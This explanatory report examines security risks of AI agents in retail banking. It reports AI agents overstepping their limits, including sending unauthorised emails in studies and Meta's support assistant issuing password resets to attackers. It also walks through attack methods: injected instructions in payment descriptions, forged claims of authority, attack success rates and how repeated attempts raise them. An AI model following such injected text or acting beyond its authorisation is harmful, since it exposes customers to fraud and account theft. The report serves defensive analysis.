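# AI agents in retail banking: security risks of connecting them to customer records, fraud systems and email

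## What a bank's AI agent can read and do

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out steps, such as looking up a record or sending a message. Retail banks, which provide current accounts, cards and loans to the public, are connecting these agents to systems that until recently only employees and conventional programs used. The most important connections for security are to customer records, fraud alerts and their case logs, and email.

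An employee who answers one complaint about a card payment may have to open several systems, compare their records and write a reply. An AI agent can go through the same steps on its own, but an attacker who can steer the agent can use whatever the bank has connected to it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, advised firms in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) to assess an agent's risk as well as its importance, because an agent on a minor task may still have access to a large amount of sensitive data. The Board published that text for consultation in June 2026. The final version followed in October, as the Bank of Japan announced in *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について*.

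### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot open a database or send a message. Most financial firms build on an outside supplier's model rather than train their own. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 63% of the firms it surveyed ran internal workflows on external models.

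Everything the model works from at a given moment is in its context, a single run of text containing the bank's standing instructions, the user's words and any data the surrounding software has fetched. Text from the bank's developers and text from a stranger arrive in much the same form, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, the model treats text hidden in data as an instruction.

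Data gets into the context in two main ways. In retrieval-augmented generation (retrieval), software searches a chosen collection of documents, such as the bank's refund policy, and adds the closest matches to the context before the model answers. Data can also come through a tool, a function the agent can call, such as "read account", "close alert" or "send email". Developers give the model a list of tools with a short description of each. To use one, the model writes a request that names the tool and fills in details such as an account number. A connector, the software that links the agent to another system, sends the request to that system. It usually presents an access token, a digital credential that lets one program act in another system without a password. The receiving system checks that the token is valid and covers the request, but it normally cannot check why the model made the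 request.

The result goes back into the context, and the model processes the whole text again and picks the next step. This loop makes the software an agent. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance defines an agentic system as one that breaks a goal into smaller tasks, selects and calls tools, observes the intermediate results and revises its approach. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the software cuts it off. The Financial Stability Board warned that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and can make an error in any of them.

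### An invented example: the disputed-payment agent

Suppose a bank runs an agent that handles disputed payments. It has four tools: "read email", "read account", "search case log" and "send email". A customer writes to say that she does not recognise a £340 card payment to an online electronics shop and wants her money back.

1. The new email starts a run. The software places it in the context beneath the bank's instructions, which tell the agent to find the payment, look for signs of fraud and answer the customer.
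2. The model requests "read account" for the customer whose address matches the sender's. The connector returns her name, her contact details and three months of transactions, with the £340 payment among them.
3. The model requests "search case log" with the name of the shop. The log returns an open alert on the payment, together with an analyst's note about two similar complaints that week.
4. The model writes a reply, which tells the customer that the bank has found the payment and is investigating it, and calls "send email".

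By the fourth step, the agent's context contains text written by the customer, the shop, a fraud analyst and the bank's developers, along with confidential account data. No employee has read anything up to this point, and the agent has a tool that can send text outside the bank. Its other tools only read information. The bank could add more tools that take actions, such as "refund payment", "block card" or "close alert". Each would save staff time but also give an attacker another action to try to trigger.

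### What separates an agent from other bank software

Banks have long used programs that answer customers or look for fraud, and many products are now loosely called "agents". A scripted chatbot follows branches that developers wrote in advance, so the bank can list everything it can say and do. An agent chooses its own sequence of steps, so the bank can list its tools but can't predict every order and combination in which the model will use them.

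A fraud-scoring model uses classical machine learning, an older family of techniques. It learns statistical patterns from past transactions with known outcomes and scores each new payment. A separate rule then holds the payment if its score reaches a set threshold. Criminals can learn to keep their scores below that threshold, but they cannot sway the model with written requests because it has no general ability to follow them.

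An agent is hardest to distinguish from an assistant that only drafts, since both may use the same language model. The Financial Stability Board describes a large insurer whose front-line staff email client details to its underwriters about 4,000 times a month. Software now analyses each email and drafts a preliminary assessment in about 45 seconds, work that used to take between one and three days. An underwriter then reviews the draft. If the insurer gave the same software a tool for sending email and dropped the review, it would have an agent that reads and answers incoming email, with no change to the model. The list of tools a system can use is therefore a better guide to its security risks than the product's name. The Financial Stability Board found that some banks' inventories of AI systems now record which tools each agent can access.

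Who runs the agent also matters. The disputed-payment agent belongs to the bank, which writes its instructions, chooses its tools and can switch it off. A customer may also use another company's agent to log in and pay bills for her, and the bank then sees only requests that appear to come from the customer. Two industry leaders warned at a June 2026 banking conference that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). Customers' agents raise separate questions about who authorised a payment and who bears the loss.

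### The three connections

For each system an agent connects to, it helps to ask what data the system holds, who can write to it, and what the agent can change through it. A good deal of the data in a bank's own database is untrusted data, meaning text that someone outside the bank can write or influence. The second question is easy to overlook because this data looks as if it came from the bank.

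**Customer records** hold identity and contact details, balances, payment histories and notes from earlier conversations. Employees and internal systems write most of this, but customers add to it when they update an address or fill in a form. Anyone who sends a customer money can usually add a payment reference that appears in the customer's transaction history. If the agent can only read records, the main risk is disclosure. It may show one customer's details to another person or collect far more records than its task requires. If the agent can also edit records, changing a phone number or email address could do more damage than making a payment, because an attacker may be able to redirect the bank's security codes and warnings, then take over the account through the ordinary login page.

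**Fraud alerts and case logs** describe what the bank suspects. An alert is a warning from a scoring model or detection rule about a payment or an account. The fraud case log is the bank's record of alerts, evidence, notes and decisions about suspected fraud. Monitoring systems and analysts write to it directly, while customers and merchants supply statements and documents as evidence. Some medium and large institutions told the Financial Stability Board that they also use generative AI in financial-crime investigations to correlate information from several sources and write investigative narratives. An agent that reads the log may therefore be reading a model's summary of a suspect's own account of events.

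Read access to this material could show a fraudster which behaviour the bank flagged. Write access is more serious because closing an alert can release a held payment or end an investigation. Even permission to add a note carries some risk, since the note stays in the file and the next analyst or agent may rely on it.

**Email** differs from customer records and fraud systems in that anyone can write to it. A shared customer-service inbox holds messages, attachments and forwarded threads, and an employee's mailbox may also hold internal discussions and password-reset links. An agent that can read an inbox routinely takes strangers' text into its context. An agent that can send email can message people outside the bank from an address that customers have reason to trust, and the bank cannot count on recalling a message once it has been sent. Many email systems allow a middle option in which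 the agent saves a draft and an employee sends it.

The Financial Stability Board noted that agents connect to databases, other firms' software and other agents, and that a compromised agent can disrupt any of them. Connections can also make each other riskier. In the disputed-payment case, permission to read the account or to send email would be fairly low-risk alone, but an agent with both could email confidential account information.

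### How far deployment has gone

In the most prominent adoption figure, 52% of financial firms are actively adopting agentic AI. The figure comes from a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, which ran between October 2025 and January 2026 and drew 352 responses from financial firms. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, from June 2026, reported it alongside the Financial Stability Board's warnings, so readers can easily mistake it for the Board's own finding.

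"Active adoption" there covers the 29% of firms that were piloting agents and the 23% that had gone further. Of the 352 firms, 203 were fintechs, younger technology-based companies that tend to adopt early. Among the 149 traditional institutions, adoption was 45%, and about half of those adopters were still running pilots. Retail banks were a small part of the sample, since no line of business made up more than 21% of it. Only 49 firms had more than 5,000 employees. Participation was voluntary and the firms assessed themselves, so the results are probably skewed towards firms that are enthusiastic about AI.

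The 52% also covers agents of every kind. Software engineering was the most mature use of AI in the survey, so some of these agents are presumably coding tools that never touch a customer's account. Cambridge Judge Business School's own announcement, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), more modestly describes the same firms as "already experimenting with agentic AI", which seems fairer. For a retail bank of any size, the figure supports the view that trials are common, but it doesn't show how many agents can read customer records or write to them.

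Named banks give a more concrete picture, though mostly of plans. In December 2025 NatWest, Lloyds and Starling said that they were working with the Financial Conduct Authority, the British conduct regulator, to prepare trials with retail customers, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*. The three had different kinds of access in mind:

- NatWest was testing agents that investigate and analyse complaints, which is close to the disputed-payment example and consists largely of reading.
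- Lloyds had begun a pilot among its employees of a tool to help customers manage their money. Its chief data and analytics officer suggested that the bank might one day move savings into tax-free accounts automatically, if customers agreed beforehand.
- Starling planned a tool that would set up standing orders and spending trackers at a customer's request, and so would write to the account from the start.

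The regulator's chief data officer expected the first consumer applications to arrive "in earnest" in early 2026. In the United States, Reuters reported that JPMorgan was using agents for back-office work. The bank declined to comment on any plans for customer-facing agents.

Fraud teams appear to be further along. At a large international bank that the Financial Stability Board described but did not name, an agent continuously looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to catch them. The bank's engineers built it in three months, on top of monitoring that already covered more than 80 million signals a day. It has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, although the case study credits the agent with only an unspecified part of the fall. The agent can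 read widely but has almost no write access, because the bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight*, also from June 2026, described agents as increasingly embedded in fraud detection and payment workflows at major banks.

*An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, October 2026), an article in the trade publication Risk.net, advised taking claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", because the industry has no clear definition of adoption and no way to measure the return on its spending. The 52% figure has the first problem, since it counts small trials and bank-wide systems alike. The research firm Gartner, quoted by Reuters, expected 40% of financial firms to be using agents by the end of 2026. It also expected companies across all industries to abandon more than 40%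 of their agent projects by the end of 2027, as costs rose and the business value stayed unclear. An abandoned project can still be a security risk if nobody revokes the agent's access tokens.

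## Why an agent can mistake data for an instruction

The disputed-payment agent in the invented example has to read text written by strangers, because the case includes the shop's description of the payment and any attachments. In an indirect prompt injection, someone with no access to the agent exploits this by putting text in data that the agent will read while doing a task for somebody else. The attack succeeds only if the model treats that text as an instruction instead of carrying on with its task.

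Email to a bank is hard for an agent to handle because the sender is entitled to ask for some things, such as a refund, but not for others, such as another customer's balance. The agent has to take requests from a message that it also has reason to distrust.

### How it differs from similar attacks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the agent's user and types the instruction into the conversation. A jailbreak usually comes from the user too, but it is meant to make the model break limits its developer trained into it, such as a refusal to write malicious software. An indirect injection may contain an ordinary instruction, such as to send an email, that does harm only because it comes from the wrong person.

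Training-data poisoning happens before the bank uses the model. The attacker plants material in the data the model learns from, and the resulting flaw remains wherever the model is used. An indirect injection leaves the model unchanged and works only while its text is in the context. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) class indirect injection, jailbreaking and poisoning as separate threats, but they trace both injection and jailbreaking to "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to keep controlling instructions separate from the content a system processes.

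Security staff most often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. Suppose a web page asks for a surname, and the program behind it pastes whatever the visitor types directly into a query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can then make the database run it.

Parameterised queries reliably prevent a database from mistaking data for an instruction. The program sends the query with a placeholder for a value, such as a surname, and sends the value separately. The database determines what the query will do before it fills in the placeholder, so nothing in the surname can change the operation.

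A language model receives instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all those before it. Developers label parts of this sequence as instructions, user messages or tool results, but the model receives the labels as tokens too. Training makes the model likely to give more weight to text under one label than another, but doesn't guarantee it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

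David C, a technical director at the centre, suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. A bank's agent can be tricked this way because its requests carry a valid access token no matter who prompted them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely to work and limit what it achieves. They should therefore, in David C's view, not use the model for any job that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Some designs use the software around the model to separate instructions from data, since the model does not separate them itself.

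### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly might not be safe. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what conditions it may pass. They apply the same test to an agent's actions.

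Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an attack need not look like an instruction. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The risk is that the approval is false, and there is no hidden command to remove. An agent that ignored all such statements would ignore genuine approvals too. Plenty of work does not depend on outsiders' claims. An agent adding up a month of card payments can disregard everything in the payment references, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that separating data from instructions suits simple uses. But banking tasks are often less simple. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that includes simulated banking, classes only four of its 16 banking tasks as fully specified by the user. Most of the rest leave a detail open, as when a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the amount is in the file.

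The argument also assumes that an attacker can supply whatever false detail would justify the action, such as a forged message from the user or an invented company policy. Real attackers control only part of the context. Someone who can write a payment reference, for example, usually can't write to the bank's record of approvals. The formal version of the argument therefore counts only the situations an attacker could produce with the access and money available, so how well this premise holds depends on the deployment.

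The easiest premise to dispute is that the agent cannot check the claim before it acts. A bank could verify the sender's identity cryptographically, look up the approval in its own records or ask the customer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that these checks are possible, but reply that each covers only some claims and an attacker can invent others. Their reply is persuasive for an office assistant with open-ended duties, but less so for a refund agent if each action depends on a few facts that the bank already holds.

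Two situations can look identical to an agent even though one involves a legitimate request and the other an attacker who has faked the same appearance. Because the agent has the same information in both, it acts with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

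The algebra is sound, but it isn't specific to language models. A bank clerk with the same forged approval and no way to check it faces the same trade-off. The proof also leaves out how often such pairs occur and how much harm each mistake does. A bank can set *p* to zero for large transfers and pass the blocked requests to an employee, accepting some delay. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that a trustworthy check removes the ambiguity and that the theorem does not show that an indistinguishable pair exists in every deployment, so the "may" in their title is important. Their argument still gives banks a good reason not to expect better training alone to solve the problem, because even a well-trained model cannot determine whether an approval is genuine if it has no way to look it up.

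### What tests of models have found

Many later tests build on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated workplaces by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. Its banking part has 11 tools, 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 of the benchmark's 629 security tests. The attack text is placed where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as in a file or the body of an email. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, a program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether, for example, money has moved, which is more reliable than asking another model to judge. AgentDojo had become a standard tool by 2025, when *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* used the banking part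 to study leaks.

Success rates from that period are mainly of historical interest. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes that attacks succeeded about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4 in InjecAgent, another early benchmark, with 1,054 test cases.

The security firm Gray Swan, with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes, held a public competition in which people attacked newer models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in the final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5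 Pro. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Gray Swan has since held further rounds, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Gray Swan also turns successful attacks into a fixed benchmark. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for 1,804 attacks, chosen because they had worked on several models, across 37 scenarios. The card also covers an adaptive test on coding tasks, in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained this attacker on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a VentureBeat article on the February 2026 system card for Claude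 Opus 4.6 give older figures that show how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker's success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 2026 attacks | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.4% / 3.6% / 4.8% | Anthropic |
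| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, 2026 attacks | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark, 2026 attacks | 15 | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks, no added safeguards | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |

Comparisons are safest between rows that share a test, though even the Gray Swan benchmark changes over time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, while the table gives 4.8% from a later version of the benchmark. Fable 5.1 is also not Anthropic's newest model, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November.

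The choice of model still makes a large difference. In the 2026 Gray Swan attacks, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted best among models from outside Anthropic, while attacks succeeded against most of the others 24% to 53% of the time within 15 attempts. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark covering models from GPT-5.4 down to small, older ones, found that 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent on average. Attacks also interfered with legitimate work, cutting GPT-4o mini's task completion rate from 77.5% to 62.6%.

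The most encouraging result for a bank concerns agents that work through tools, as the disputed-payment agent does. Tool use was the weakest of the three settings in the competition, with 4.82% of attacks succeeding. On the 2026 benchmark, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 0.0% for Fable 5.1 in tool use, even after 15 attempts. But those attacks were fixed in advance, and the same model did much worse against an attacker that had practised on the test scenarios.

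### What training and filters achieve

Developers can train a model to rank the bank's instructions above the user's and to treat text in tool results as having no authority. They can also mark the data, for instance with tags or with a reminder before each tool result not to obey anything in it. A third defence is a filter, which inspects text going into or out of the model and blocks what looks malicious. Many filters are small language models trained on examples of injections.

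Anthropic tested how much filters help in its adaptive coding test. When it switched on "probes", which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, the attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26% of attempts to 2.05%. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios. For Opus 5 with extended reasoning, the success rate fell from 2.68% to 0.39%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell from 27 to 11.

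These results also show why a fixed test can mislead. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 on the fixed benchmark, but the adaptive attacker succeeded more than three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5. The two tests cover different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a bank that chose between the models on the fixed benchmark alone could choose badly. A fixed test contains only attacks that somebody has already written, and developers can train against the same patterns, while a live attacker sees what failed and tries something else. David C is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

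Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether filters could detect false claims of authority, using 4,200 pairs of realistic work emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply or made a neutral request. Neither email contained the usual vocabulary of prompt injection. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The filters had only the email to go on, but detecting the false claim requires comparing the email with what the user actually authorised.

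Training did not help either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an assistant a read-only task and counted how often it sent an email anyway. When the email it read claimed authority, an ordinary Llama model sent one in 54.0% of cases, while SecAlign, a version that Meta had trained to resist injections, did so in 88.2%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught SecAlign to resist only the obvious patterns.

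A second model then rewrote the emails after each failure, with up to 15 rounds in each of three separate runs per scenario. The original emails had fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.67% of cases. The rewritten ones succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by including a forged earlier message from the user. The setup favoured the attacker, which could read the assistant's standing instructions, and those instructions told the assistant to send emails without asking first. An attack also counted as successful if the assistant merely sent an unauthorised email, which falls far short of moving money. Even so, anyone relying on the 0.67% figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

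Explicit rules reduce some errors. In 100 further scenarios without an attacker, a colleague's email mixed a permitted request with one that needed approval. GPT-5.2 wrongly contacted an outsider in 65% of them, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external messages required approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

### How much repetition helps an attacker

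A low success rate offers less protection when attempts are cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the competition's lowest rate, 0.5%, that chance is 4.9% after ten attempts, 39.4% after 100 and about 99.3% after 1,000. If an attacker could put each attempt in the reference of a one-cent transfer, 1,000 attempts would cost €10 before fees.

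Published figures contradict the assumption that repeated attack attempts are independent. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 4.7% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases after ten tries and 99% after 100. The Decoder reports 33.6% and 63%, so assuming independence gives a fairly accurate estimate for a few attempts but too high an estimate for many. Anthropic's coding test shows the same pattern. If each attempt had independently had a 9.26% chance of success, almost no scenario would have withstood 200 attempts, but nine of the 40 did.

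The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed against half of a bank's agents and none succeed against the other half. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen agent succeeds is about 50%, not the 99.3% it would be if every agent had the average rate. In the competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios.

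Repeated attempts with the same text aren't independent either. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A text that fails is probably more likely to fail the next time, so 1,000 copies of one payment reference are equivalent to far fewer than 1,000 fresh attempts. For the same reason, a text that works is dangerous to every customer whose agent reads it. Across the whole competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the participants weren't running out of ideas.

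Detection can change the result more than any of this. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the bank notices each failure with probability *d* and shuts the attacker out the first time it does, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). With *p* at 0.5%, noticing one failure in 100 cuts that chance to about 33%, and noticing one in ten cuts it to about 5%. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this purpose, because attackers usually need to refine their text. The agent's own warnings can also help, although training can weaken them. On about 4,300 older injections written by people, the ordinary Llama model and SecAlign both sent no emails, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%.

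This calculation assumes that the attacker practises on the bank and can't return under another name. Many attackers could practise elsewhere, since most financial firms use models from outside suppliers and attackers can often buy access to the same ones. Attacks also carry over between models. Those that beat Opus 4.5 worked on the competition's other models 44% to 81% of the time. The attacker would still have to guess the bank's instructions and tools, which Anthropic gives as one reason real attacks are harder than its tests. But a bank that counts on noticing hundreds of failed attempts may see only the last few.

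## Customer-service agents and access to customer records

The disputed-payment agent in the invented example finds a customer's record by matching the address on her email. The match is weak evidence of who wrote the message and doesn't show what the writer is allowed to see. But once the agent has opened the record, it acts as though the bank had confirmed both the writer's identity and their right to see the record.

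Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation determines what that person may see or change. A man asking about his mother's account can pass authentication by logging in as himself, but he needs a signed mandate from her to see her balance. A mandate to view the account does not necessarily let him change her address.

With a service agent, the bank must also decide whose authority the agent uses to open a record. The bank can give it an access token that covers only the customer in the conversation, or one that covers every customer, since the agent will eventually serve them all. The broad token is easier to build with, but if a son asks for his mother's balance, the database will return it to the agent whether or not he has a mandate on her account. Whether he sees the balance then depends on the model.

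*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally do not train models to question a user's authority, so models are badly suited to deciding whether a request is authorized. The agent's access token may also allow more than the job needs. Willing (2026), in *When AI Agents Take Actions*, warns that developers rushing to add AI features often grant broad access to customer or billing systems, so an agent that only has to read a balance may be able to edit it.

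### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy", for a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority, comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper tells a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, was allowed to write to its own folder so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same folder. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that folder, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

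Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both the user and the company, but no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have been enough, because the folder held other sensitive files. Hardy proposed that the user give the compiler a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, which a user without that permission would not have.

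A bank's agent can expose another person's records if a customer types that person's account number and the agent passes it to "read account" under its own broad token. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) calls an agent a confused deputy when it opens a resource that it is permitted to access but the user it is acting for is not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an assistant for everyone's salary. The employee has properly logged in but has no right to the personnel database, which the assistant can access for administrative work. The assistant should have acted with the employee's permissions instead of its own. A bank can enforce this by having the connector take the customer number from the login session and ignore any number the model supplies.

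That remedy does not protect against text from strangers. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The customer in the conversation may be entitled to the record, so a permissions check would find nothing wrong.

The problem is harder to see when one agent hands work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user asking an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes that request to a finance agent without telling it that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential, so it makes the payment.

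David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule that came out of an online exchange between two developers. Taken literally, this would disable most banking assistants, because the model would lose access to the customer's account as soon as it read a stranger's payment reference. In David C's more practical example, a model that reads email from random outsiders should not have privileged tools. For a service agent, this would mean that a model that reads payment references cannot also change a customer's phone number.

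### A two-cent transfer to a bank's assistant

Blue41, a security company that sells monitoring for AI agents, tested the assistant in the app of what it calls "a leading European bank". The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sent €0.02 to the target's account and put instructions for the assistant in the payment description.
2. The target opened the app and asked the assistant a routine question, such as "Show me my recent transactions".
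3. The assistant fetched the transactions, including the attacker's, and the software added them to the model's context.
4. The model followed the hidden instructions. The assistant then showed the target a phishing message, a fake request from the bank to log in again.

The attacker did not need malware or access to the target's phone. The bank had correctly authenticated the customer, who was entitled to see every transaction on the list, but the assistant still used its position in the bank's app to act for whoever had sent the two cents.

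Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS*, which describes a chatbot flaw that ran code in a banking session, gives the limit for payment references on euro transfers as 140 characters. That appears to be enough space for attack instructions. Blue41's co-author Thomas Vissers, posting as tvissers (2026), discussed the test in the Hacker News forum thread *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*. One reader there counted 132 characters in the attack text and sent it between two of their own accounts without difficulty. Another suggested spreading a longer text over several transfers.

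Blue41 showed that a stranger could make the bank's assistant display a false message. It did not show money leaving an account or a customer giving up a password, and it published no success rate. The customer would still have had to believe the message and act on it. Vissers agreed that this was "not a one-click account takeover", but pointed out that any question that makes the assistant fetch recent transactions can trigger the message, even if the customer doesn't ask about the suspicious payment. The message is also more convincing than a phishing email because it appears inside the app and can mention real payments.

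The evidence comes from a company with a product to sell, and some forum readers complained that it was an advertisement without proof. But the mechanism is ordinary, since AgentDojo and later benchmarks simulate much the same attack.

According to Blue41, the bank's existing filters caught a crude injection with high confidence but missed one written to resemble ordinary transaction data, without stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The filters checked the transaction description on its own, but the text became dangerous only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and produced an answer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails got past filters for a similar reason.

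Blue41 and the bank discussed four remedies: keeping unnecessary transaction fields away from the model, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in the assistant's answers, and monitoring its behaviour. Blue41 reports that it and the bank later confirmed that the bank's changes had fixed the vulnerability, but it doesn't say which of the four the bank adopted. Restricting links would have removed the easiest route to a fake login page, although a message could still include a phone number for the customer to call.

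Removing the descriptions from the model's context would be more thorough. One reader in the thread that tvissers started proposed having the model put a placeholder in its answer, which ordinary software would replace with the real description on the customer's screen. That works for a list of recent transactions, but another reader objected that the model has to read the descriptions to answer a question like "Which of these were for groceries?" A bank would have to decide which questions justify the risk of letting the model read them.

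### How attackers used Meta's support agent

In a much larger case, the attackers did not need hidden text. In March 2026 Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could carry out some requests itself, including password resets on Facebook (Meta, 2026). It also began offering the assistant to some people who could not log in to their accounts. By the end of May, attackers were using the assistant to take over Instagram accounts, including those of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force.

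Krebs on Security (2026) described the method from a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the target's home town. They then requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes a message from a video that begins "Just link my new email address" and gives the target's username. The assistant then emailed the attacker a one-time code for setting a new password.

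Meta told regulators that the attacks began on 17 April and that it discovered them on 31 May. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. The true figure may be lower. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska describes its count of 37 users in that state as an upper bound, because some of the resets may have come from the accounts' real owners.

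Early reports disagreed about whether the attack could bypass two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as the password. MacRumors (2026) wrote that it had appeared to do so in some cases. Meta stated in its letter that attackers could log in only where the owner had not switched on two-factor authentication, and the hackers said their method failed against accounts protected by it. Meta and the hackers had little reason to coordinate their stories, so their version is more credible.

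Sources differ on what went wrong at Meta. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security) describes hackers repeatedly tricking a chatbot. Meta said the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but a bug in separate code meant the system never checked whether the email address matched the one on the account. Willison (2026), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", thought the case hardly qualified as an example.

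Both descriptions can be true. The attacker asked for something the tool was built to provide, and the software that should have blocked the request had no working check. If Meta's explanation is right, even a model that resisted every prompt injection could have sent the same reset link. Authentication failed, and the agent became a confused deputy because it could start resets for accounts belonging to people it had never identified. Meta switched the tool off, cancelled the outstanding reset links and promised to fix the email check before restoring it.

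### Account recovery at a bank

Banks have to offer account recovery, which is a natural target for thieves because it exists for people who cannot pass the normal checks. A customer who has lost her phone and forgotten her password has to prove who she is some other way, and a thief who claims to have lost the phone looks much the same to the bank. Changes of contact details carry a similar risk, since they can redirect the bank's security codes to a thief.

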